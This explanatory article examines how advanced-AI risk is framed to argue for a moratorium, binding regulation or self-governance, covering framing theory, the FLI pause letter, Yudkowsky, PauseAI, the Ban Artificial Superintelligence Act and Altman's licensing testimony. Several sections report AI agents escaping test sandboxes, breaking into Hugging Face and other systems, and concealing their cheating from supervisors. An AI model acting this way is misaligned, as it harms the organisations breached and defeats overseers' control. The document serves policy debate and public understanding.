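# How the risk of advanced AI has been argued as a case for a moratorium, regulation or self-governance

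## What a policy frame is, and how the three goals differ

Since the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, a growing number of researchers, executives, campaigners and politicians have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and, at worst, kill everyone. They disagree about what to do about it. Some want a moratorium, which here means a stop to the development of the most capable systems. Others want binding regulation, meaning legal duties on AI developers that a public authority can enforce. Others favour self-governance, in which companies set their own rules, alone or together, without legal compulsion.

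The argument became widely known in March 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. By September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly disputing whether to slow down, while President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, as The Indian Express reported.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The set of models it covers keeps changing, so a law that uses the term needs a fixed test, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

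Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. Bills and campaigns set different thresholds for it, so a ban on superintelligence could leave today's frontier models unaffected or cover their immediate successors, depending on the wording.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems. This could happen without a system being malicious or conscious, if it pursued an assigned goal by means nobody wanted and could get around attempts to stop it. Alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals that match human intentions and values.

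Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills all humans. Existential risk is wider because it also covers a permanent loss of human control that people survive.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The main worry is that capabilities could advance faster than both testing and legislation if each generation of models shortens the work on the next. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that the industry slow down and gave early signs of this process as one of his two reasons.

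The usual terms for these risks are not neutral. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to reserving "safety" for extinction risk, because biased software in law enforcement also threatens the safety of the people it affects. They also find "long term" misleading, because failures of control could do serious harm within a decade.

### Frames and remedies

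Communication scholars study such choices of description as framing. Probably the best-known definition comes from Entman (1993), *Framing*: to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Someone who frames an issue does up to four things: defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and proposes a remedy. Entman's example is American news during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy. A policy frame is likewise a way of presenting an issue that specifies what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done.

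To show how much presentation can matter, Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also averages 200 saved. With this wording, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that same programme, 22 per cent chose it. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it changed a reader's mind, because readers bring their own beliefs.

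Entman's account of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War is closer to the AI case. American elites argued over two options, war soon or sanctions first with war probably later. Hardly anyone in that circle argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news. With little publicity, negotiation gained too few supporters to put pressure on politicians to consider it. A remedy can thus drop out of a debate without anyone having refuted it. Entman also draws on the sociologist William Gamson to argue that once an expression has become standard, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. Campaigners deciding between "pause", "freeze", "ban" and "pacing" face that risk whichever word they choose.

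Sociologists who study protest movements divide framing a little differently. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, review a scheme they had published in 1988. Its parts are diagnosis (what the problem is and who is to blame), prognosis (what should be done) and motivation (why anyone should join in). *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin course reading list, traces the idea to a 1973 textbook by John Wilson.

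The separation matters because groups can agree on the diagnosis but disagree on the remedy. Case studies in Benford and Snow's review suggest that remedies are one of the main ways organisations within a movement differ. In the American movement against the death penalty, for instance, abolitionists wanted to end capital punishment while litigators tried to save their clients one at a time, though each group considered the other indispensable.

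The AI debate contains disagreements of the same kind. The following three positions all start from the danger of frontier systems but call for different responses. Amodei's second reason for slowing down was a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, went beyond their assigned tasks. He concluded that capability gains should come slowly enough for alignment, monitoring and security work to catch up, but said this did not mean stopping. David Krueger, who researches responsible AI at the University of Montreal, wants companies to stop building more powerful AI. He told The Indian Express that their work "could kill us all" and that "regulation is not enough". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked for mandatory national rules, arguing that voluntary commitments were insufficient.

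Benford and Snow note, however, that people who agree on the nature of a problem often disagree about its source. Activists against nuclear weapons in the 1980s variously blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the arms industry, capitalism, an outdated geopolitical order, and one or both superpowers. The source people blame tends to narrow the remedies they find reasonable. In the case of AI, someone who blames weak safeguards at particular firms has little reason to want a worldwide halt. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence will not expect a better safeguard to help, and someone who blames commercial rivalry will doubt any promise that a firm can drop when a competitor pulls ahead.

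People who diagnose the problem differently can also support the same remedy. Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotyped camps, one concerned with present harms such as discrimination and the other with uncontrollable future systems. They argue that, in practice, people in both camps want robust regulation and support many of the same proposals.

Activists in the nuclear disarmament movement who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and motivated themselves by appealing to duty instead. Campaigners who warn of human extinction have an obvious reason to fear the same effect.

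### Four questions for comparing the goals

Labels alone do not show what a proposal would do. Four questions separate the goals more reliably.

| | Moratorium | Binding regulation | Self-governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts?** | Governments, by law or treaty; in the voluntary version, the laboratories together | A legislature sets duties; regulators and courts enforce them | Companies, alone or by agreement with each other |
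| **Are developers compelled?** | Yes under a ban or treaty; no under a voluntary pause | Yes, through penalties or orders | No; staff, customers, investors and rivals can only apply pressure |
| **What happens while evidence is missing?** | Development stays stopped | It depends on the law: under a licence the developer waits, under a disclosure rule it proceeds and reports | Each company decides, usually by tests and thresholds of its own choosing |
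| **What ends the restriction?** | A date, a condition such as proof of safety, or nothing specified | The developer meets the duty; the law itself stays until lawmakers change it | The company judges its safeguards sufficient, or rewrites its rules |

The goals differ most on the third question, because evidence about systems that do not yet exist is always incomplete. Under a moratorium the developer bears the burden of that uncertainty, and under most self-governance the public does. Regulation can place it on either. According to The Indian Express, proposals before the US Senate in September 2026 would place it on each in turn: developers could have to demonstrate their safety measures and submit systems to government-backed testing, and in the most serious cases courts could block a release. A licence whose conditions no developer can meet would in practice be a moratorium.

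The question of compulsion matters most where firms compete. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts two precedents. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference did much to keep early genetic engineering from outpacing knowledge of its risks. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. These two cases suggest, but cannot establish, that scientists restrain themselves and companies do not.

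The questions also help classify proposals that don't clearly fit one column. A company that decides on its own to halt a training run is practising self-governance, even though work stops as it would under a moratorium, because nobody compelled it and it alone decides when to resume. "Pacing", Amodei's word for slowing capability gains without stopping development, could belong to any column until its advocates say who would enforce it. A person can also support approaches from more than one column, just as a company can follow its own policy while asking for a law.

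### One incident, several conclusions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models. This activity came mainly from an unreleased research model.

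OpenAI learned of the breach only well after Hugging Face had alerted the FBI, according to The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’*, which relies here on Reuters. OpenAI had also failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from OpenAI's own technical findings. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July.

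People with very different goals drew on these events, or argued in their aftermath:

- **For a moratorium:** Krueger, commenting on the recent disclosures, welcomed a growing public mandate for action and said that it should go to an immediate international moratorium with no end date.
- **For law:** OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that would include independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and the reporting of incidents.
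- **For better company safeguards:** OpenAI slowed its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported.
- **For no new restriction:** Trump argued that slowing the American industry would play into China's hands, though he was answering calls for a slowdown in general and not discussing the break-in.

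Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help defenders build better protection.

The facts alone do not determine which of these responses is right, partly because the diagnosis was itself in dispute. Some cybersecurity experts blamed human error, since OpenAI had apparently failed to isolate its test environment properly. That reading supports a repair at one company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself went further, concluding that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security and involved behaviour that had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the break-in. If so, a better-sealed test environment would contain the behaviour without removing it.

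Even if OpenAI's reading of the incident is right, each remedy needs a further premise. Advocates of a moratorium have to argue that more capable models would do much worse and that no safeguard available soon would contain them. Advocates of regulation have to argue that companies will not take enough care unless they are made to, and they can cite the missed warnings as evidence. Those content with company safeguards have to trust that the company that missed the signs in spring will catch the next ones. Those who argue from competition with China can accept every detail of the incident and still hold that falling behind would be worse.

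### Three different moratoriums

The word "moratorium" has three objects in American debates about AI, and support for one says little about support for the others.

A moratorium on training frontier models would stop developers from building more capable systems. Krueger wants one in response to extinction risk and loss of control.

Residents and local officials often want a moratorium on building data centres, the large computing facilities that train and run AI models, because of electricity prices, water use, noise or the loss of land. Voters in some places have decided by ballot whether to have one. A person can support such a moratorium without having any view on superintelligence. It might slow AI development by limiting the supply of computing power, but it would not stop a company from training a stronger model in the facilities it already has, or from building elsewhere.

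A moratorium on state AI laws has nearly the opposite effect. Congress would temporarily bar states from enforcing their own AI rules, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate rejected one such proposal by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. The moratorium would bind the states, and developers would have fewer duties while it lasted unless federal rules filled the gap. Someone who wants to halt frontier training would normally oppose it, so a headline about politicians "backing an AI moratorium" can describe either side of the argument.

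## The case for a moratorium: from a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

People who want to stop the training of frontier models argue that nobody can yet reliably control a system much more capable than its makers, and that such a system may arrive before anyone learns how to control it. They add that competition keeps any one company from waiting, and that developers should have to show that such a system is safe before they build it. Their demand went from a request in March 2023 that laboratories wait six months to a bill in the US Congress by September 2026 with prison terms of up to 20 years.

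### The argument for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the starkest version of the argument in Time in March 2023. He wrote that a superhuman system would kill people, even without hating them, if it pursued a goal that took no account of them and sought the resources that keep them alive. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but he argued that nobody would survive this failure to try again. The field had taken more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman systems safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could easily take half as long.

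That argument was mostly theoretical, but its advocates now have incidents to cite. When Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced his bill to ban superintelligence, his office pointed to several, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had also got into four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from third-party evaluators' test environments, and had then reached the real systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. For anyone worried about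 control, this is worse than the break-ins, because it suggests that clearer instructions would not have helped.

Such incidents show that developers sometimes fail to contain the systems they already have, but not that a more capable system would escape permanently. A configuration error is an ordinary mistake that can be fixed. Advocates of a moratorium reply that if containment fails against today's models, they see no reason to expect it to hold against better ones. Opponents can answer that safeguards improve too, and that failures like these lead developers to improve them.

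No experiment can settle this in advance, so advocates rely heavily on testimony. Sanders told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that he was no expert but listened to experts. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying in earnest that AI could kill all humans. Several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill in September. One of them, the Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path, as the Associated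 Press reported in Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Hinton's figure is a judgement, since there is no record of past superintelligences to calculate it from. It is mainly evidence that people who know the technology well, including some who build it for a living, do not think the danger is remote. Employees who sign public statements are the ones who feel most strongly, so their signatures are weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

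Advocates do not leave the decision to these companies because the companies are competing with each other. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suspected that the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to keep training, and argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. On this view, each laboratory would stop if it could trust the others to stop too. Sanders's bill rests on a harsher assumption, that each laboratory would most like to race ahead while its rivals wait. In that case, the laboratories would break their promises, and only penalties would stop them. According to MeriTalk, his office complained that the big companies had spoken of pausing if safety fell behind but had taken no meaningful steps to back up their words.

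Before Sanders's December speech, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear that humans could lose control of them, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). But a company that halts on its own cannot stop the others, and if the most worried firm drops out, less worried ones take the lead. Advocates of a moratorium therefore want a rule that binds every developer at once.

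The remaining premise is that developers bear the burden of proof. The 2023 letter called for powerful systems to be developed only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Sanders made the same point in December with everyday products. He said that an unsafe toy that injured children would cause an uproar, and that the health department would shut a restaurant that made its customers sick. Both comparisons fit regulation better than a moratorium, because toy makers go on selling toys and the inspectors in his example arrive after someone has fallen ill. They support a ban only if one adds that humanity might not recover from the first AI accident. Sanders conceded that AI might turn out well without safeguards from Congress, but he preferred not to take the risk.

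This reasoning can hold without a high probability of disaster, as long as the disaster would be irreversible and waiting would do little harm by comparison. Critics dispute the second condition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, answered Sanders that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The harm of waiting would also be irreversible for patients who die in the meantime. Advocates can reply that narrower systems might deliver many of the same benefits. Even Yudkowsky said that he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, provided that it never learned from internet text or reached the level of talking and planning.

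A moratorium would make people safer only if researchers used the time to learn how to control advanced AI, and some of that research needs capable models to study. If development stopped at the present frontier, researchers would still have today's models. But Yudkowsky wanted the permitted amount of computing power to fall year by year, which would gradually make it impossible to train models of that strength again.

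### From six months to no end date

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

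A week later the institute explained that the pause would apply only to the very few developers able to train such models, and would not affect other AI research or products already on the market. It answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It admitted that the necessary safety measures would take longer than six months, but hoped that companies would stop racing and start coordinating, and that the pause would direct political will towards those measures. By the institute's own count, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by then, although someone had added false names to the early list. Later press coverage showed that the signatories' private motives were mixed.

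The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had halted their experiments with recombinant DNA before the conference, where they agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. Biotechnology made huge progress afterwards. This precedent supports a short pause with a planned restart much more than it supports a permanent ban.

No government imposed the moratorium, and developers kept racing to train larger models. The institute had told critics that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That argument does not apply to an indefinite stop, so most later proposals include some way to bind foreign developers.

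Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In Time he called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of chips used for training, track chip sales, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should be willing to destroy it by air strike, even at the risk of war. Readers remembered the air strikes. They follow from his premise that everyone will die without a moratorium, because a limited war would be a smaller loss. Someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at one in ten can accept the moratorium and reject the air strikes.

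PauseAI, a protest movement founded in the Netherlands in the spring of 2023, wants governments to agree by treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve training runs and deployments. The pause would then end one training run at a time, as developers satisfied the agency, which makes the proposal hard to distinguish from a very strict licensing system.

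In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In its one operative sentence, the signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*). The second condition gives the public a veto even if the scientists are satisfied. Hinton signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Other signatories included Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Such different people could agree more easily because the sentence doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would measure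 consensus or buy-in. David Krueger's 2026 call for an immediate, indefinite international moratorium goes further, because he wants companies to stop building more powerful AI of any kind.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, then put the prohibition into a bill. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. It would permanently ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. It would also pause work on advanced AI systems that already exist or soon will. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally counts a system as "advanced AI" if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations,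 a threshold that a new secretary of AI would adjust every year. During the pause, developers could not train or modify such systems, fine-tune them (adapt finished models with further training) or deploy unreleased ones. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval.

Under the bill, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve and give up its charter. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar issued when they announced the bill, compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the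 United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders's model is Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their many differences.

| Demand | What it would stop | Who would order it | For how long | What would lift it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Future of Life Institute letter** (March 2023) | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The laboratories, or governments if they failed to agree | At least six months | The end of the agreed period | None named |
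| **Yudkowsky in Time** (March 2023) | All large training runs | Governments, by international agreement | Indefinitely | No condition named | Destruction of rogue data centres, by air strike if necessary |
| **PauseAI** (from 2023) | Training of the most powerful general systems | Governments, by treaty, with an international agency | Until developers can build them safely | The agency's approval | Left to the treaty |
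| ***Statement on Superintelligence*** (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Nobody named | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in | None named |
| **Krueger** (2026) | Building more powerful AI | Governments, internationally | No end date | No condition named | None named |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban** (September 2026) | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence | Congress | Permanently | Repeal | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
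| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause** (September 2026) | Training or changing systems above 10²⁵ operations; releasing new ones | Congress | Until the new department is working | A fully staffed department with safety rules in force | Prison, fines or a ten-year ban from the industry for certain violations; dissolution of the company |

The Act's pause ends once a department is running, whereas the 2025 statement makes the end of its prohibition depend on what scientists know. The department can hire its staff and publish its rules without anyone having learned to control a superintelligence. An administration that disliked the department could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. The Act's permanent ban would remain even if scientists one day agreed that superintelligence is safe, unless a later Congress repealed it.

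Both versions of the bill went to committee, and the Associated Press considered them unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Sanders plans to reintroduce his version in January 2027, when a new Congress sits and unfinished bills lapse. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day. The campaign for a ban also has a bill in the United Kingdom, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel.

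### Why the target moved from GPT-4 to superintelligence

A limit set at a particular model soon becomes outdated. In March 2023 no customer had used a model stronger than GPT-4, so a pause there would have taken nothing away from anyone. Two years later ordinary subscribers were using much stronger models every day, and a campaigner who still wanted to stop at GPT-4 would have been asking them to give those models up.

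A ban on superintelligence targets something that nobody has built, rather than tools that people already use. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the sponsors as opposing only one type of AI, and the ban's advocates praise other types. The preamble to the 2025 statement welcomes AI tools that could bring health and prosperity. Sanders insists that he is no Luddite and that AI can help in health care and scientific research. Tom's Guide told its readers that the Act would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The benefits lost to a ban, such as the cures and savings that ITIF expects, lie in the future, and people seldom campaign for a product they have never used.

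Such a ban is weak because it restrains nobody until someone comes close to breaking it. Developers cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so they have to train it and test it. A company could therefore build one permitted system after another and discover that it had crossed the limit only after doing so. Sanders and Casar seem to expect this. Their summary gives the new agency the task of supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which presupposes that somebody has already built one. If it had the abilities that the sponsors fear, officials could hardly count on being able to destroy it.

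Other provisions of the Act would apply earlier. On the sponsors' press call, Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement and called that critical, Common Dreams reported. Inspectors could check whether a laboratory was letting AI systems do AI research long before anyone had to decide whether the result was superintelligent. The pause on advanced AI would also apply early, because the amount of computation is known before training begins.

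The pause also undoes some of the benefit of targeting superintelligence instead of current systems. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the Act's threshold. The part of the Act that would take effect first therefore sets a limit close to the one in the 2023 letter. Users could keep their current chatbots, but companies could not release the next model or fine-tune a covered one. Read literally, the prohibition on modifying covered systems would even forbid further training that made them safer.

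### What would count as superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The summary of 3 September defined it as an AI system with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and included systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. In the announcement of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, superintelligence "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". That announcement does not include the phrase about easy modification.

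The difference in wording determines whether the frontier models of 2026 would have been legal, and the first wording would very probably have banned them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute wrote that the AI systems of that time were already "human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks". If that was true of GPT-4, a ban on AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks would have covered products that had been on sale for years.

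The models of 2026 are more likely to fall outside the Act under its later wording, but this depends on whose performance a model must exceed. Frontier models already outperform an average adult in so many written and mathematical tasks that a government lawyer could make a reasonable case that the Act covers them. That case would be much weaker if the comparison were with the best specialist in each field. Somebody would also have to decide how to count domains, including whether mathematics is one domain or twenty and whether managing a project for a year counts as one. The 2025 statement sets a higher bar than either version of the Act. Its preamble refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so people who signed it did not endorse the threshold that Sanders and Casar chose by doing so.

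The sponsors' alternative test is whether a system could disempower humanity, even if it is not generally superhuman. The September summary gave "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as an example, but the later announcement mentions only overthrowing it, which narrows the test considerably. In December, Sanders said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system, which he called the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government. Such an agent could arguably undermine a government, but such a breach falls far short of overthrowing one.

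The bill would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence, The Standard reports. This provision may affect current models more than either test would, because programmers at AI companies already write code with frontier models. A regulator could therefore apply it to those models without deciding how intelligent they are.

This kind of vagueness is a bigger problem in a criminal law than in an open letter. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, and an engineer facing 20 years in prison would certainly challenge the law on that ground. Supporters of the ban can fairly reply that a department with scientific advisers could turn the general words into measurable tests, and that developers may stay well away from a limit nobody can locate exactly, which is what the supporters want. A precise limit also has a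 weakness, because a company can stay just under 10²⁵ operations and use better algorithms to get a stronger model from the same computation.

Opponents also gain from a loose definition, because they can describe the ban by its broadest reading. ITIF called the bill a ban on "advances in artificial intelligence", which was not much of an exaggeration given the first wording and the pause. The word "superintelligence" also became less clear the week the bill was introduced, when Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake.

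### Data centres as an indirect route

Sanders and other progressives tried to stop the construction of data centers six months before they had a bill against superintelligence. On 25 March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The sponsors' reasons go well beyond local residents' complaints, and the bill's opening findings quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

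Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the bill's operative clause, which would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that ensures the safety and prosperity of Americans. That legislation would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Inaction by Congress, which now lets developers carry on, would instead keep construction stopped, giving the companies with most to lose a strong reason to want an AI law.

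This approach avoids the problem of definitions, because inspectors can identify a construction site without defining intelligence. The ban on upgrades would stop companies from getting around a ban on new buildings by installing better chips in existing ones. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, which would make it harder to move the work abroad.

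But data centre construction is only loosely linked to the danger. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, and more efficient methods would let them do more with that capacity every year. The moratorium would also delay data centres meant for ordinary services that nobody considers dangerous. The condition for lifting it doesn't mention control of advanced systems, so Congress could satisfy it with a law about jobs, privacy and product safety that left the development of superintelligence legal.

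## The case for binding regulation: licences, audits and disclosure

Many people who fear losing control of advanced AI would rather bind its developers by law than stop them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws, while Congress was still arguing over its own in December 2026. These laws impose much lighter duties on developers than would the licensing system that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the Senate in 2023.

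### Why a law rather than a halt or a promise

Supporters of regulation usually begin with the examples of medicines and aircraft. An American company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed trials of its safety and effectiveness, and an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Makers in both industries have to produce evidence before the public bears the risk, yet they have kept bringing out new products for decades.

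The second argument is competitive pressure, which advocates of a moratorium also cite. If the law requires every developer to run the same tests, no developer loses customers to a rival by running them or can drop them when money gets tight. Supporters told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that leaving safety to the companies is becoming riskier because AI systems are doing more of the development work and revealing less of their reasoning. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, said that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

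Regulation is also easier to defend than a moratorium because it lets development continue. Someone who wants to halt frontier training has to argue that nothing milder would work, while someone who wants incident reports only has to argue that they are worth the trouble. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, could therefore co-sponsor a bill on emergency shutdowns and still say that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

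The comparison with drugs and aircraft has a weakness, though. Regulators of medicines know roughly what a good trial looks like, and engineers understand why wings break. Nobody has a comparable test to show that a model much more capable than its makers will stay under control. An inspector can check whether a company followed its safety plan, but that helps little if no adequate plan exists. Aviation also shows how oversight can weaken. Before the two 737 Max crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

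Legislators would have to act before they know how large the danger is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to do so. It bases this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. The legal claim is ambitious, since lawyers still dispute what the principle requires. Even if the claim is correct, it does not settle which remedy to choose, because a government could meet this duty with either a ban or an audit.

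In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States, and Congress responded the next year by requiring makers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, complained in September 2026 that Congress was waiting for documented harm before regulating AI, as it had with social media, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

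### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee. He said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked which rules he would write, and Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any development effort above a certain scale of capability, and could revoke the licence. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the models against those standards.

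Some senators took this as candour. Dick Durbin of Illinois said he could not remember large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Altman's business was very popular at the time, and he was asking for an authority that could close it. He also said the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects, whose developers publish their models for anyone to use and modify.

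Others saw Altman's call for licensing as a bid to protect OpenAI from competition. Licences keep newcomers out, and in May 2023 OpenAI led the field. It could afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up could not, and an agency with no expertise would have to learn from OpenAI's engineers which tests were sensible. The economist George Stigler had argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and also wanted an agency, warned the senators about this kind of regulatory capture, in which rules look strict but mainly keep small competitors out.

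The testimony fits both readings, so OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence. Eight days after the hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law, though he soon withdrew the remark. The company opposed California's safety bill in 2024. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release models would be disastrous, and in September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. If OpenAI had been counting on licences to keep out its rivals, Altman would hardly have called prior approval disastrous two years later. The company's opposition to the California bill, the first serious attempt at binding rules, also suggests that it did not think such rules urgent. The record fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI prefers federal rules to state ones and wants rules that do not delay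 a release.

Congress did not create the agency. Licensing largely disappeared from mainstream American bills until Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar revived the idea of federal approval in their proposed ban on superintelligence.

### California's SB 1047

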